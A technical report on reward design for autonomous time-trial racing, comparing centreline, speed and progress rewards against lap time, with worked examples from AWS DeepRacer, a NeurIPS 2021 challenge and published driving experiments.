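# Reward design for time-trial racing: centreline rewards, lap time and proxy objectives in autonomous driving

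## The time trial, the fastest line and how a learning driver is paid

Reward design is the part of machine learning in which engineers choose the quantity that a learning program tries to maximise. In autonomous racing, the program steers, accelerates and brakes a car, and the engineers want it to get around the track in the shortest possible time. Very few of them train it on lap time, and the rest reward it for something they can measure from moment to moment, usually something related to the centreline, the curve midway between the track's edges. Researchers study how well these rewards substitute for lap time, and how the car behaves when they are poor substitutes.

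The time trial is the simplest setting for the problem. The Sports Car Club of America's *Time Trials Defined* describes events in which drivers compete for the fastest lap or elapsed time over a set course. They may share the track, but they do not race wheel to wheel. Contests for self-driving cars often clear the track altogether. Under the Automotive AI Challenge's *Rules*, each team drives with no other vehicles or obstacles on the track, and the shortest driving time over a fixed number of laps wins. Beginners also start with time trials. AWS's *Create a virtual community race*, a guide to the DeepRacer miniature self-driving car, lists the time trial as the least complex of three race types and notes that models trained for it converge faster, meaning they settle into steady behaviour after less training.

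A time trial has no opponents to overtake or block, so all drivers, human or not, can be ranked by lap time alone. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2021) compared a learned driver with 52,303 people who had driven the same car on the same track in an online time trial. The learned driver completed a lap in 1 minute 15.913 seconds. The fastest player's best lap took 1 minute 16.062 seconds, and the median player's took 1 minute 22.300 seconds.

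The *true objective* of a time trial is lap time, the time a car takes to complete one valid lap. A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that someone optimises instead of the true objective.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy* by trial and error. The policy is the rule that turns what the car observes into steering, throttle and brake, and in the work described here it is nearly always a neural network. At each *time step*, a short interval of fixed length, the policy receives an observation and picks an action, the car moves, and a formula written by the engineers produces a number called the *reward*. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

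*Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The simulated car, a model of a real one at a tenth of full size, makes a hundred decisions a second. The observation contains the car's forward and sideways speed, its rate of rotation, its distance from the centreline and angle to it, and the curvature of the track at five points ahead, half a metre apart. The action is a steering angle and a target speed. The set-up does not specify which line the car should drive.

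The training algorithm maximises the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt. Usually it counts later rewards for less:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma), at most 1, is the *discount factor*. With γ = 1, a metre gained at the end of the lap counts as much as a metre gained now. With γ = 0.98, a reward fifty steps away counts for a little over a third of its full value, and one five hundred steps away counts for almost nothing. The discount factor therefore sets how far ahead the car benefits from planning, and a small change in it can alter the driving as much as a change in the reward.

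Each attempt is called an *episode*. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan, 2021) defines an episode as one lap, or less if the car crashes. Ilie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ending. An episode *terminates* when the car leaves the track, after which it can earn no more reward. An episode is *truncated* after 4,096 steps, about 41 seconds, because the simulation has to stop at some point. When an episode is truncated, the algorithm adds an estimate of the reward the car would have gone on to earn. Without that estimate, the algorithm would treat running out of simulation time as being as bad as driving off the track.

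### Coordinates that follow the track

To pay a car for where it is or how far it has come, an engineer needs coordinates that bend with the road. Four quantities do most of the work:

- *s*, the distance along the centreline from the start line to the point on the centreline nearest the car
- *d*, the car's offset from that point, positive towards the inside of a bend
- κ (kappa), the curvature of the centreline there, which is one divided by the radius of the bend and zero on a straight
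- θ (theta), the heading error, the angle between the car's direction of travel and the direction of the centreline

When a car slides, its nose may not point where it is going, so θ has to describe the direction of travel. In *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work with cars that drift through corners, so they add the angle of the slide to the angle of the body before taking the cosine.

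The rate at which a car moving at speed *v* gains distance along the centreline is

ds/dt = v cos θ / (1 − κd)

The numerator is the part of the car's speed that points along the track, and the denominator corrects for the bend. A car on the inside of a corner follows a circle of radius 1/κ − d, which is smaller than the centreline's, so it turns through the corner's angle faster than a car on the centreline at the same speed. Multiplying its angular speed by the centreline's radius gives the formula. On a bend of 20 m radius, a car 4 m inside the centreline gains 1.25 m of centreline for every metre it drives, while a car 4 m outside gains only 0.83 m.

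The formula fails where κd reaches 1, at the centre of the bend's circle, because every point of the arc is equally near the car there and *s* has no single value. On most corners the centre is far off the tarmac, but a wide track around a very tight hairpin can come close to it. *A Singularity Avoiding Track Model for Race Car Optimization* (2026) is about track descriptions that avoid this failure.

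In these coordinates, engineers use the centreline to measure how far round the track the car has got, wherever the car is on the road. The centreline becomes a target only when the reward penalises *d*. Much of the confusion about "centreline rewards" comes from conflating these two uses, which lead to very different driving.

Lap time follows from the rate of progress. Crossing a short piece of centreline ds takes ds divided by that rate, so over a lap of centreline length L

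T = ∫₀ᴸ ds / (ds/dt) = ∫₀ᴸ (1 − κd) / (v cos θ) ds

The *minimum-lap-time problem* is to choose the steering and pedal inputs over a full lap that minimise the lap time T, while the car obeys the laws of physics and stays between the track edges. *Track-centric Iterative Learning for Global Trajectory Optimization in Autonomous Racing* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also requires the car to finish the lap in the state it started in, so that the solution can be repeated.

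Zhao and colleagues point out that writing the problem in terms of distance rather than time is practical because the lap always ends at L, while the finishing time is unknown until the problem is solved. The change takes little extra work. *A 2-DOF MultiBody Track Joint for Race Car Optimization* (2026) makes it by dividing every other rate of change in the car model by ds/dt.

### One corner, worked through

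The integral seems to be highest when a car drives fast, points along the track and keeps to the inside of every bend. Limited grip prevents a car from doing all three at once. To follow a circle of radius *r* at speed *v*, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and on a flat road without downforce its tyres can supply at most μg, where μ is the grip coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². The top cornering speed is therefore √(μgr). Here *r* is the radius of the car's path, and a driver with room to spare can take a path with a larger radius than the corner's.

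The centreline of a right-angled bend might be a quarter circle of radius R = 20 m, with a straight on either side. The middle of the car can move up to a = 4 m from the centreline in either direction, and μ is 1. The widest arc that fits starts at the outer edge on the approach, touches the inner edge halfway round and returns to the outer edge on the exit, a line racing drivers call out-in-out.

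The arc's radius ρ comes from a little geometry. Let x be the distance between the centre of the bend and the centre of the arc, which lies further back along the line that halves the corner. The arc touches the inner edge, so ρ − x = R − a. It also meets the outer edges of the straights, so ρ − x cos 45° = R + a. Subtracting one from the other gives x(1 − cos 45°) = 2a, and hence

ρ = R − a + 2a / (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 16 + 27.3 ≈ 43.3 m

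Using the four metres of room on either side more than doubles the radius. The arc starts 19.3 m before the bend and ends 19.3 m after it, so a fair comparison covers that whole stretch for every car. The table also includes a car that hugs the inner edge. In the last column, every car enters and leaves the stretch at 20.6 m/s, braking and accelerating as hard as grip allows in a straight line.

| Line | Radius in the bend | Top speed in the bend | Distance driven | Time at that speed throughout | Time arriving and leaving at 20.6 m/s |
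|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner edge | 16 m | 12.5 m/s | 63.8 m | 5.1 s | 4.2 s |
| Centreline | 20 m | 14.0 m/s | 70.0 m | 5.0 s | 4.3 s |
| Widest arc | 43.3 m | 20.6 m/s | 68.0 m | 3.3 s | 3.3 s |

A centreline car that holds a constant speed loses 1.7 seconds in a single corner. In the last column, which assumes the car can accelerate at 1 g, it still loses a full second. That figure understates the loss, because hardly any car can accelerate at 1 g at these speeds. A real one would leave the corner slower and lose more time on the next straight.

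The inner edge is the shortest line by more than 4 m, and a car on it clears the bend itself in about 2.0 seconds, against 2.2 on the centreline. But the car also has to slow down more, so whether it saves time overall depends on how hard it can brake and accelerate. The wide arc is fastest because it spreads the turning over the straights as well as the bend.

On the approach to the wide arc, the car gains 20.6 m of centreline per second. Just before the bend, it is cutting across the road at about 26 degrees, and progress drops to 18.5 m/s because some of its speed is sideways. Progress then peaks at 25.8 m/s at the inner edge. Judging the car only by its progress just before the bend would penalise the manoeuvre that makes the corner fast.

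Fuchs and colleagues trained a policy that learned this manoeuvre without human demonstrations or a planned path. It used the whole width of the road, much as the fastest human did. The game's built-in driver kept a safety margin from the walls, which forced it into tighter curves at lower speeds. On the same track, its lap was slower than those of 82.6% of the human players.

Over a whole circuit, the gain from a racing line depends on the width of the track. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) estimates that in a student racing competition whose courses are only about 3 m wide, following a racing line instead of the centreline could cut lap time by roughly 9.8%, or two seconds. Many teams still follow the centreline because it is simpler, and because knocking over a cone loses them time and leaving the track invalidates the run. This is a sensible choice when their control of the car is uncertain,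 though they would lose more time by it on a wider track.

### The shortest line, the least curved line and the fastest line

The term "racing line" can refer to three different curves: the shortest line, the minimum-curvature line, which bends as little as possible over the lap, and the minimum-time line, which gives the lowest lap time T for a particular car. *Computing the racing line using Bayesian optimization* (2020) notes that people use the term for either of the last two but reserves it for the minimum-time line, as this report does.

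The curves differ because grip limits a car only some of the time. Where the tyres are at their limit, a gentler curve lets the car go faster. On a straight the engine limits the speed, so a gentler curve doesn't help and extra length adds time. The minimum-time line balances curvature against length at every point, and the right balance depends on the car. For example, the speed limit in *Formula RL* (2021) adds downforce to gravity, so a car with large wings can take a given radius faster. The balance also depends on engine power, brakes and the next corner, since a driver may give up the ideal exit from one bend to be well placed for another.

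Finding the minimum-time line is slow, and engineers were using proxies for it, usually curvature, before anyone trained a policy. In *A Sequential Two-Step Algorithm for Fast Generation of Vehicle Racing Trajectories*, Kapania, Subosits and Gerdes (2019) first hold the path fixed and compute the fastest speeds along it. They cap the speed at every point using the grip formula, sweep forwards to lower any speed the engine could not reach, then sweep backwards to lower any speed from which the brakes could not slow the car in time. Next they hold the speeds fixed and shift the path to reduce its curvature. They repeat both steps until the predicted lap time stops falling, which took four or five rounds when they started from the centreline of Thunderhill, a 4.5 km circuit in California.

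In simulation, the curvature method gave a lap of 136.4 seconds, and a method that minimises lap time directly gave 136.7. A self-driving Audi TTS took 138.6 seconds on the curvature method's line and 139.2 on the direct method's, while a professional driver's fastest lap was 137.7. The proxy gave the faster lap in both tests because the direct method can get stuck on a line that is faster than similar lines but not the fastest overall, and its designers had also restricted it to curves of a particular shape. A proxy that is optimised well may therefore give a better lap than the true objective optimised poorly.

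The curvature proxy lost time at one corner, a sharp right-hander on a steep descent. It swung out to the far edge of the road, while the direct method kept a shorter line near the inside. Kapania and colleagues suggest accounting for the slope or adding a penalty for distance.

Other comparisons show a larger time loss from using the proxy. The survey *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022) cites a circuit on which a minimum-curvature line gave a lap time of 86.13 seconds and a minimum-time optimisation gave 84.90, a gap of about 1.4%. The size of the gap depends on the track and the car. On an oval, where speed hardly varies, it almost disappears, so *Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) treats the minimum-curvature line as a good approximation to the fastest one.

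Planners that recompute their route while driving use a second stand-in for lap time. They look only a few seconds ahead, so they maximise the distance covered in a fixed time instead of minimising the time for a whole lap. *Search-Based Task and Motion Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) presents this as equivalent to minimising lap time, but Nam and colleagues argue that a short horizon restricts the planner to locally optimal solutions. Their criticism holds wherever the benefit of a manoeuvre falls beyond the horizon, as when a slow, well-placed corner exit lets the car carry more speed down a long straight.

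### Why lap time makes a poor training signal

A policy could in principle learn from lap time alone, receiving no reward until it crossed the finish line and then a larger reward for a faster lap. Fuchs and colleagues wanted a fast lap but rejected this approach because lap time is "a very sparse reward signal". A *sparse* reward is zero at nearly every step, while a *dense* reward gives some information at each one.

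One problem with using lap time as the reward is that it arrives only once per lap. The simulated cars made ten decisions a second during training, so a 76-second lap contains about 760 decisions. With the discount factor of 0.982 used for this car, a reward at the finish line would shrink to about a millionth of its size when discounted back to the start of the lap. Raising the discount factor towards 1 would reduce this shrinkage, but the return would then sum the consequences of hundreds of later actions, making it a noisy measure of any single action's effect.

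A worse difficulty comes at the start of training, when the policy steers more or less at random and leaves the road at the first bend, if it gets that far. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the total time can be computed only after a full lap. If lap time were the only reward, early crashes would all earn the same zero, and the algorithm could not learn that surviving three corners is better than hitting the first wall. Dense rewards do not always solve this. Zhao and colleagues rewarded their drifting car at every step and added a finishing bonus that shrank by about 18% for each extra second, but an ordinary learning algorithm with strict collision penalties still spent more than 350 episodes with a negative score. They addressed this with a sequence of lessons that progressed from a straight road to hairpins to a full circuit.

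Once the car can finish, the lap time does not show which actions gained or lost time, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. In simulated laps of Thunderhill, for example, the curvature method's line finished 0.3 seconds ahead, but it gained time early in the lap, lost some in the middle and gained again towards the end. A learner given only the total time would credit every action on that lap equally, including those in the corner where the line was poor.

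A fixed penalty for every step adds up in proportion to the time taken. Ilie and colleagues use one in a second task, where the car must recover from a skid. The car loses 0.01 per step, gains 100 for recovering and loses 50 for leaving the lane. This works because many recoveries take a fraction of a second, so the outcome comes soon after the actions that caused it. Over a lap, the same penalty would not help the car tell good actions from bad ones, because it is identical for both. For the racing task, they reward progress instead.

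Sparse rewards can nonetheless produce competent racing. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained drones to fly through gates. One version was rewarded only for passing gates and completing laps, with small penalties for crashes and violent control, while another received a dense reward for approaching the next gate. Flying alone on two courses without obstacles, the densely rewarded drone was faster, averaging 4.76 and 5.68 seconds a lap against 5.29 and 6.42 for the sparsely rewarded one. With obstacles on the simpler course, the sparsely rewarded drone completed 98% of its runs and the densely rewarded one completed none, because going around an obstacle meant moving away from the gate and losing reward. The experiment shows that a dense reward can hurt performance when it discourages the right move, but it doesn't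 show that lap time works as a training signal, because a reward per gate is much more frequent than a reward per lap.

Evans and colleagues tested a sparse reward that gave a simulated car 1 for finishing a lap, −1 for crashing and 0 at every other step. The network only corrected the steering of a conventional path-following program, which made finishing much easier than it would be from scratch. The car learned to complete the lap in 10.7 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds under the best of their rewards that gave feedback at each step. The comparison slightly overstates the case against sparse rewards, because this one was the same for slow and fast laps and so gave the car little reason to hurry beyond the effect of any discounting.

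Most designers therefore train the driver on a proxy and use lap time to judge the finished driver. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) is typical. It defines performance as minimal lap time, but rejects raw lap time as a reward because it is too sparse, and mainly rewards distance gained along the centreline instead. This is a *progress reward*, which uses the centreline to measure how far the car has travelled. A *position reward* is given for staying close to the centreline. Some designers use a precomputed racing line instead of the centreline for either type of reward.

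## Paying the car to stay near the centreline

The best-documented position reward comes from DeepRacer, a 1/18-scale self-driving car that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built to teach reinforcement learning. Users write a short function that sets the reward for each step, train a policy in a simulator, and race it there or on a real track. The first example in AWS's documentation rewards the car for being near the centreline. Many people have therefore tried to win time trials with a reward that does not depend on time, and some of them recorded their results.

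### The car and the league

*DeepRacer* (Balaji, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) describes the original set-up. The car cost $400. The policy's only input came from a camera that took 15 images a second, which the software shrank to 160 by 120 pixels and converted to greyscale. The policy chose one of ten actions for each image, so a time step lasted a fifteenth of a second. Each action combined one of five steering angles with one of two throttle levels. The simulator used a map and the car's position to compute the reward, but the policy received neither. On a real track, the car runs the trained policy without computing a reward, because the reward is needed only in training.

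To find the centreline, the simulator pairs points on the inner edge of the track with points on the outer edge and takes the middle of each pair. The centreline is the line through these midpoints, which are called *waypoints*. Progress is the share of the line's length that the car has covered. The line also shows how far the car has strayed, and a car more than half a track width from it counts as off the track. An episode starts at one of the waypoints and ends when the car finishes a lap or leaves the track.

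Balaji and colleagues had two reasons to reward the car for staying close to the centreline, both concerned with keeping it on the road rather than with lap time. At the edge of the track, a small deviation puts the car off the road. The camera may also lose sight of the track there, and a policy with no memory of earlier pictures then has no information to steer by. They write that staying near the centre "leads to a stable policy".

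According to AWS's *The end of an era* (2025), more than 560,000 people from over 150 countries took part in the DeepRacer League in its six years. The 2024 season was the last, and Simon Hill won its final in Las Vegas with an average lap of 8.353 seconds. By 15 December 2025, AWS had withdrawn the service from its console and stopped selling the cars on amazon.com. Organisations now run an open-source successor, DeepRacer on AWS, in their own accounts. AWS's *Overview* (2026) lists custom reward functions and community races among its features. AWS's guide to the new version, *Create a model*, describes a time trial as going "around the track as quickly as possible", and its first sample reward for time trials is still the one for staying near the centreline.

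### What a lap earns

The reward depends on one measurement, the distance from the middle of the car to the centreline. AWS sets the bands as fractions of the track's width:

| Distance from the centreline | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% of the track's width | 1 |
| Up to 25% | 0.5 |
| Up to 50% | 0.1 |
| Further out | 0.001 |

The track for the 2024 final was 76 cm wide, so the car would have received the full reward only within 7.6 cm of the centreline. The reward function has no term for speed, time or progress, yet AWS judges a trained model by its average time over three consecutive laps.

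The car receives a reward at every step, so a lap that takes longer has more rewarded steps. At 15 steps a second, a car that stays in the innermost band for a lap of T seconds receives a total reward of 15T. The table gives the return for three laps. In the third, the car follows a racing line and spends half its steps in the 0.1 band. The racing line is faster because it makes the bends gentler. The discounted figures for that lap assume that the steps in the 0.1 band are spread evenly around the track.

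| Lap | Steps | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.999 | Return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centreline, 24 s | 360 | 360 | 302.4 | 97.3 |
| Centreline, 12 s | 180 | 180 | 164.8 | 83.6 |
| Racing line, 10 s | 150 | 82.5 | about 77 | about 43 |

Ranking the cars by reward reverses their order by lap time. The racing-line car would earn 30 less than the 12-second car even if it never left the centre, because it finishes sooner, and moving towards the edges reduces its reward by another 67.5.

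Discounting narrows the gap between the two centreline laps, because the slow car's extra steps come at the end and count for less. The slow lap still earns more at a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, AWS's default, and at 0.99, the lowest value AWS recommends. Chung (2020), in *A Short Ride on AWS DeepRacer 2020*, trained a car on this reward with γ = 0.9, at which both laps earn almost exactly 10. With that setting the car gains almost nothing by driving slowly, but it also plans less than a second ahead.

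The slow car earns more because the episode ends at the finish line. If every episode lasted 24 seconds instead, the slow car would complete one lap and the fast car two, but both would earn 360, so speed would not affect the reward. The same would hold if the training algorithm treated the finish line as a truncation and added an estimate of the reward still to come, as Ilie and colleagues did when their simulation reached its time limit.

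Even so, a learner would have a reason to drive more slowly, because leaving the track ends the episode and forfeits all the reward that would have followed. If a faster pace brings a one-in-ten chance of going off halfway through, it lowers the expected return by 5%. A human racer accepts some risk of a spin for the sake of a quick lap, but nothing in this reward makes up for the expected loss, since a quick lap earns no more than a slow one.

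Some of Balaji and colleagues' figures fit this account. They trained cars with a maximum throttle of 1 m/s, and in simulation these took about 35 seconds a lap. Elsewhere they equate that lap time with 0.5 m/s, so the cars averaged about half their nominal maximum speed. Balaji and colleagues do not attribute this to the reward, and there are other possible causes. Chung notes that the speed in a DeepRacer action is a throttle setting, which the car takes time to reach, so a policy that keeps switching between settings will average less than the maximum.

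### The NeurIPS 2021 challenge

The NeurIPS 2021 DeepRacer challenge, a public competition run by AWS with the competition platform AIcrowd, scored entrants with almost the same reward. It was part of the AI Driving Olympics, a series of contests for self-driving machines. The stated goal was to train a model that could "complete a lap as fast as possible without going off track" while avoiding objects on the road. In the first round, from September to November, entrants submitted policies to a simulator. In the second, models that scored above a threshold in simulation would drive a real car on a real track. The competition page listed four measurements for the real track: laps completed, lap time, returns to the start line and objects avoided.

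One entrant found that the simulator's leaderboard followed a different rule. In the forum thread *Regarding evaluation criteria for online submissions*, unnikrishnan.r reported that in every evaluation, faster agents on the racing line scored "much lower" than agents that drove along the centreline as slowly as they could. The leaderboard scores were also very close to the agents' average rewards, and the entrant asked whether this was a bug. A second entrant had noticed the same problem and suspected that the scoring had changed between rounds.

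An organiser replied that this was not a bug. Both rounds rewarded staying close to the centre, and the leaderboard showed the average total reward over several episodes. The organiser called this a proxy that was "good enough as the action space does not allow stopping". The competition was mainly meant to test how well policies transferred from simulation to a real car. The formula for the real track used waypoints crossed and time, and the final prizes would depend on the real-track leaderboard, with a small weight on the simulation scores.

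The organiser is right about stopping, because a minimum speed prevents the car from parking on the centreline and collecting the full reward at every step without ever finishing. But the minimum speed only limits how long a lap can take. Within that limit, a slower lap still scores higher, as unnikrishnan.r had observed, so the best strategy for the leaderboard was to drive down the middle at the lowest speed available.

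Moving the final prizes to the real track was a better safeguard, because a formula that includes time gives entrants a reason to train for speed. But models still had to pass a threshold on the simulator score before anyone would test them on the real track, so a fast racing-line policy could have failed to qualify because it was fast. The simulator score alone also decided the first round's prizes. AIcrowd's page promised $500 in AWS credits to each of the top ten entrants in that round, which came to $5,000, half of the credits on offer. The second round offered the other half, with $1,000 for each of the top three and $500 for each of the next four, as well as three cars.

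### Common repairs

AWS tells users to think of a reward function as an incentive plan and warns that a careless one can have the opposite of the intended effect. Its guides offer several alternatives to the plain centreline reward, and each fixes one of its faults. Most of them still give the car a positive reward at every step, so slower laps still have an advantage because they take more steps and collect more rewards.

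The mildest change, AWS's third example, discourages zig-zagging by multiplying the reward by 0.8 whenever the steering angle exceeds 15 degrees. Without it, the car earns the same anywhere in the innermost band, whichever way it points, so it can weave without losing reward, and may even gain some because weaving makes the lap longer. AWS says the penalty teaches the car to drive smoothly in the simulator, and that the habit probably carries over to the physical car. But the penalty is too small to affect pace. A 24-second lap on the centreline with every step penalised would still earn 288, against 180 for an unpenalised 12-second lap.

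A second example ignores the centreline. The car earns 1 at each step if all its wheels are on the track and its middle is at least 5 cm inside the border, and 0.001 otherwise. The car is free to choose its own line, so the 10-second lap would earn 150 instead of 82.5, provided the car kept clear of the border. That is still less than the 12-second lap would earn, and far less than the 24-second lap would. AWS describes this reward as easy to understand but likely to need longer training. A car drifting towards the edge earns the same as one in the middle of the road until it gets too close to the border, so the car has less to learn from early in training.

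Rewarding speed is the obvious next step. One sample in AWS's guide gives 1 per step at 1 m/s or more and 0.5 at lower speeds, as long as the car stays on the track. At 15 steps per second, a 12 m lap at 1 m/s takes 12 seconds and earns 180. A lap at 0.5 m/s also earns 180, because it takes twice as long at half the reward per step. A lap at 2 m/s takes 6 seconds and earns 90. Without discounting, this reward gives the car no reason to prefer 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s, and it discourages speeds above 1 m/s.

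If the reward is the car's speed, the undiscounted return for a lap is proportional to the distance driven, because speed summed over equal time steps gives distance. A fast lap and a slow lap on the same line therefore give the same return, and a longer line gives more. Chung calls this reward naive and imagines a car that circles forever, collecting reward without finishing. Discounting helps a little, since a fast car collects its reward sooner.

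Drivers often add speed to a position reward instead, and which lap earns more can then depend on the discount factor. On the 12 m lap, suppose the car earns 1 for being near the centre plus its speed in metres per second. Without discounting, the lap at 1 m/s earns 360 and the lap at 0.5 m/s earns 540. The slow lap still earns more at γ = 0.999, by about 454 to 330, but the fast lap earns more at γ = 0.99, by about 167 to 146. Both discount factors are on AWS's list of recommended values, so the same reward function could favour opposite driving styles for two drivers who chose different values. In the AWS forum thread *how to increase the speed of a deep racer car*, one respondent states flatly that adding speed to another reward will make the car go slower. In this example, that holds at AWS's default of 0.999 but not at 0.99.

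Chung also tried rewarding speed only where a long straight lay ahead, which applied to two stretches of the track. Lap times did not improve, even with an added restriction on steering, and Chung reported finding no good way to use speed in the reward.

Bonuses for progress per step come closer to the true objective, because they compare how far the car has gone with how long it has taken. In AWS's sample, the car earns 1 per step and a further 10 at every hundredth step if it is ahead of the pace for a 300-step, 20-second lap. The 12-second car passes one check and earns 190, while the 24-second car fails all of its checks and earns 360. The faster car would score higher only if the bonus exceeded 180. Even then, a lap of just under 20 seconds would score higher than both, because it lasts long enough to collect the bonus twice.

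Another AWS example can be mistaken for a progress reward. For a straight track, AWS suggests rewarding the car at each step with the percentage of the track it has completed so far, to discourage driving backwards. Because this rewards the car's position, a car near the finish keeps receiving nearly the maximum reward until it crosses the line. At a steady speed, a run of 180 steps would receive about 9,050 in total and one of 360 steps about 18,050. Rewarding the distance *gained* since the last step avoids this, since the rewards over a lap then add up to the same total however long the lap takes.

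Some competitors quickly abandoned the default stepped centreline reward. In *Breaking in to the Top 10 of AWS Deepracer Competition*, mickqg (2020) recalls spending the first few days on trial and error, and realising that the stepped reward was too coarse and that one with a continuous slope pushed the model towards the desired behaviour much faster. The replacement aimed at efficient progress and speed, and mickqg rated it good enough for the top quarter of the leaderboard. This is one racer's account, not a controlled test, but the reasoning is sound because a stepped reward is constant within each band and so doesn't indicate which way to move.

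*MicroRacer* (2022), which presents a different racing simulator for teaching, criticises DeepRacer for letting users adjust little except the rewards, and calls manipulating rewards "a bad and easily biased way of teaching a behaviour". The first criticism no longer fits well because, according to AWS's current guide, users can also choose the learning algorithm, its settings and the car's list of actions. The second is stronger, because several of the repairs above appear to reward speed but don't when the rewards are added up over a lap.

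### What the experiments measured

Arithmetic shows which lap earns the most reward, but a policy trained for an hour or two may earn far less. A few experiments on DeepRacer, most with obstacles on the track, measured how trained cars drove.

Tian, Guerra John and Yang (2023) tested the centreline reward most directly, in *Unraveling Reward Functions for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing in AWS DeepRacer*. They put three slow-moving cars on the track and trained one policy on the default centreline reward, one on AWS's obstacle-avoidance reward, and one on a prototype that added a bonus for passing correctly. Each policy trained for an hour and then drove ten laps. The centreline policy was the slowest, taking 7.0 seconds a lap longer than the prototype policy and 5.4 seconds longer than the obstacle-avoidance policy. It also crashed 1.6 more times per lap than the prototype policy, but it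 left the track least often, 0.5 times a lap against 0.8 for each of the others.

The crashes, rather than following the centreline, could explain all of the extra seven seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in Amazon Web Services DeepRacer* (Petryshyn, Postupaiev and colleagues, 2024) lists a five-second penalty for each crash in a similar DeepRacer evaluation. At that rate, 1.6 extra crashes would add eight seconds. Tian and colleagues do not state whether their lap times include such a penalty. The off-track count is the more useful result, because a reward that ignores other cars was bound to do badly with three of them in the way.

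In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Racing and Object Avoidance on AWS DeepRacer*, McCalip, Pradhan and Yang compared three rewards on a track with three stationary cars. One reward guided the car along a path computed in advance with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. Another steered it towards the furthest point in its line of sight, and the third was what they call the Centerline model. At their best, the A* cars averaged 11.98 seconds a lap, the line-of-sight cars 13.08 and the Centerline cars 14.27. The Centerline model also needed the most training, at three hours, compared with one and a half hours for the A* model and half an hour for the line-of-sight model.

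The name is misleading, though, because the model used AWS's fourth example, which gives a fixed reward for staying inside the borders and a larger one for keeping away from obstacles, with nothing extra for being near the centre. The result shows that a planned path can beat a reward that leaves the car to find its own, here by 16%, but it does not measure how much time a car loses by staying on the centreline. The researchers also kept the cars between 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, so no reward could have slowed them much.

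Petryshyn and colleagues started from the same fourth example. Their car crashed 48 times in three laps and took 6 minutes 31 seconds, without leaving the track. Most of the crashes happened when it turned into an obstacle in the other lane, which the reward did not penalise. Also penalising those approaches cut the crashes to 15 and the time to 2 minutes 40 seconds. With a smooth version of the reward and the same pair of cameras, the car crashed 16 times. When the researchers fitted a single camera and a laser scanner instead, it crashed twice with the smooth version and 10 times with the stepped one. The smooth reward may well have helped, but only with a sensor that could detect obstacles beside the car.

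None of these three comparisons tests the centreline reward against an alternative on an empty track, as in a time trial. The closest DeepRacer account to such a test is the forum report from the NeurIPS challenge, which ranks agents by score and gives no lap times.

Koparan and Javadi (2024), in *DeepRacer on Physical Track*, used an empty track and kept the default reward fixed while varying the training settings. They allowed only one speed, 1.4 m/s, so the car could not slow down. In simulation, six models trained for an hour left the track 26 times in 18 laps, and six trained for two hours did so 17 times. Training with the centreline reward in simulation was not enough to keep the car on the physical track, where the counts were 233 and 213, each over 48 laps, or between four and five times a lap. The best of the one-hour models managed two clean laps out of eight.

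### The case for the centreline

The centreline reward gets a car round the track after very little training, as its designers wanted. Balaji and colleagues report that training can converge in under five minutes and about 5,000 simulated steps, and that a policy trained for that long could drive a real track at 0.5 m/s. Chung's first car, trained on the default reward with a top speed of 1 m/s, finished its laps stably in about 36 seconds. Even among cars that never finish a lap, one that begins to drift late can earn more reward than one that begins early.

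A centreline reward also suits a contest where mistakes are penalised. In the 2024 final rounds, one racer's 8.635-second run looked good enough to qualify until officials checked the video and found that all four wheels had left the track. AWS notes that the track was nearly 30% narrower than those of the previous five seasons and forced the cars to follow its shape closely. A narrower track leaves less room for a racing line, so a car loses less time by staying near the centre. The league also assessed finalists on consecutive laps instead of a single lap, which favours a car that seldom leaves the track.

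The link between caution and reliability is weaker on real tracks than in the simulator. Balaji and colleagues tested policies trained with different maximum speeds, giving each 30 attempts at real tracks in varied conditions. The policy trained at up to 0.33 m/s succeeded 4 times, while those trained at up to 1.67 and 2.33 m/s succeeded 23 and 24 times. A policy trained only at low speeds is poorly prepared for a car that moves faster than the simulated one. Their best policy combined a high training speed with other measures, such as randomly changing the colours in the camera image, and succeeded 27 times. It lapped consistently in 11 seconds.

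An engineer can keep the centreline reward's quick start and remove its incentive to go slowly by switching to a reward more closely tied to lap time once the car can finish. AWS advises users to begin with a simple reward, copy the trained model and continue training it with a better one. Chung points out that the reward can change at any time, but the number of actions is fixed because it is built into the policy's network. An engineer can assign higher speeds to the existing actions, though Chung warns that the effect is hard to predict.

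## Paying the car for progress along the centreline

A progress reward pays the car for the distance it has gained along the centreline since the previous step. The simulator projects the car onto the centreline to find its distance *s* from the start, and subtracts the last reading:

rₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁

A car that advances 5 m along the centreline in a tenth of a second receives a reward of 5. The formula does not include the offset *d*, so leaving the centreline carries no penalty. Weaving adds no reward, because only the part of the car's velocity that points along the track increases *s*. Reversing makes the reward negative and cancels what the car gained on the way forward. At the finish line, *s* falls from the track's length L back to zero, so unless the programmer adds L back, a car that completes a lap loses the whole lap's reward in a single step.

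### The fixed sum and the sources of time pressure

Over a lap of N steps, every reading except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the payments collapse to

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_N − s_N₋₁) = s_N − s₀ = L

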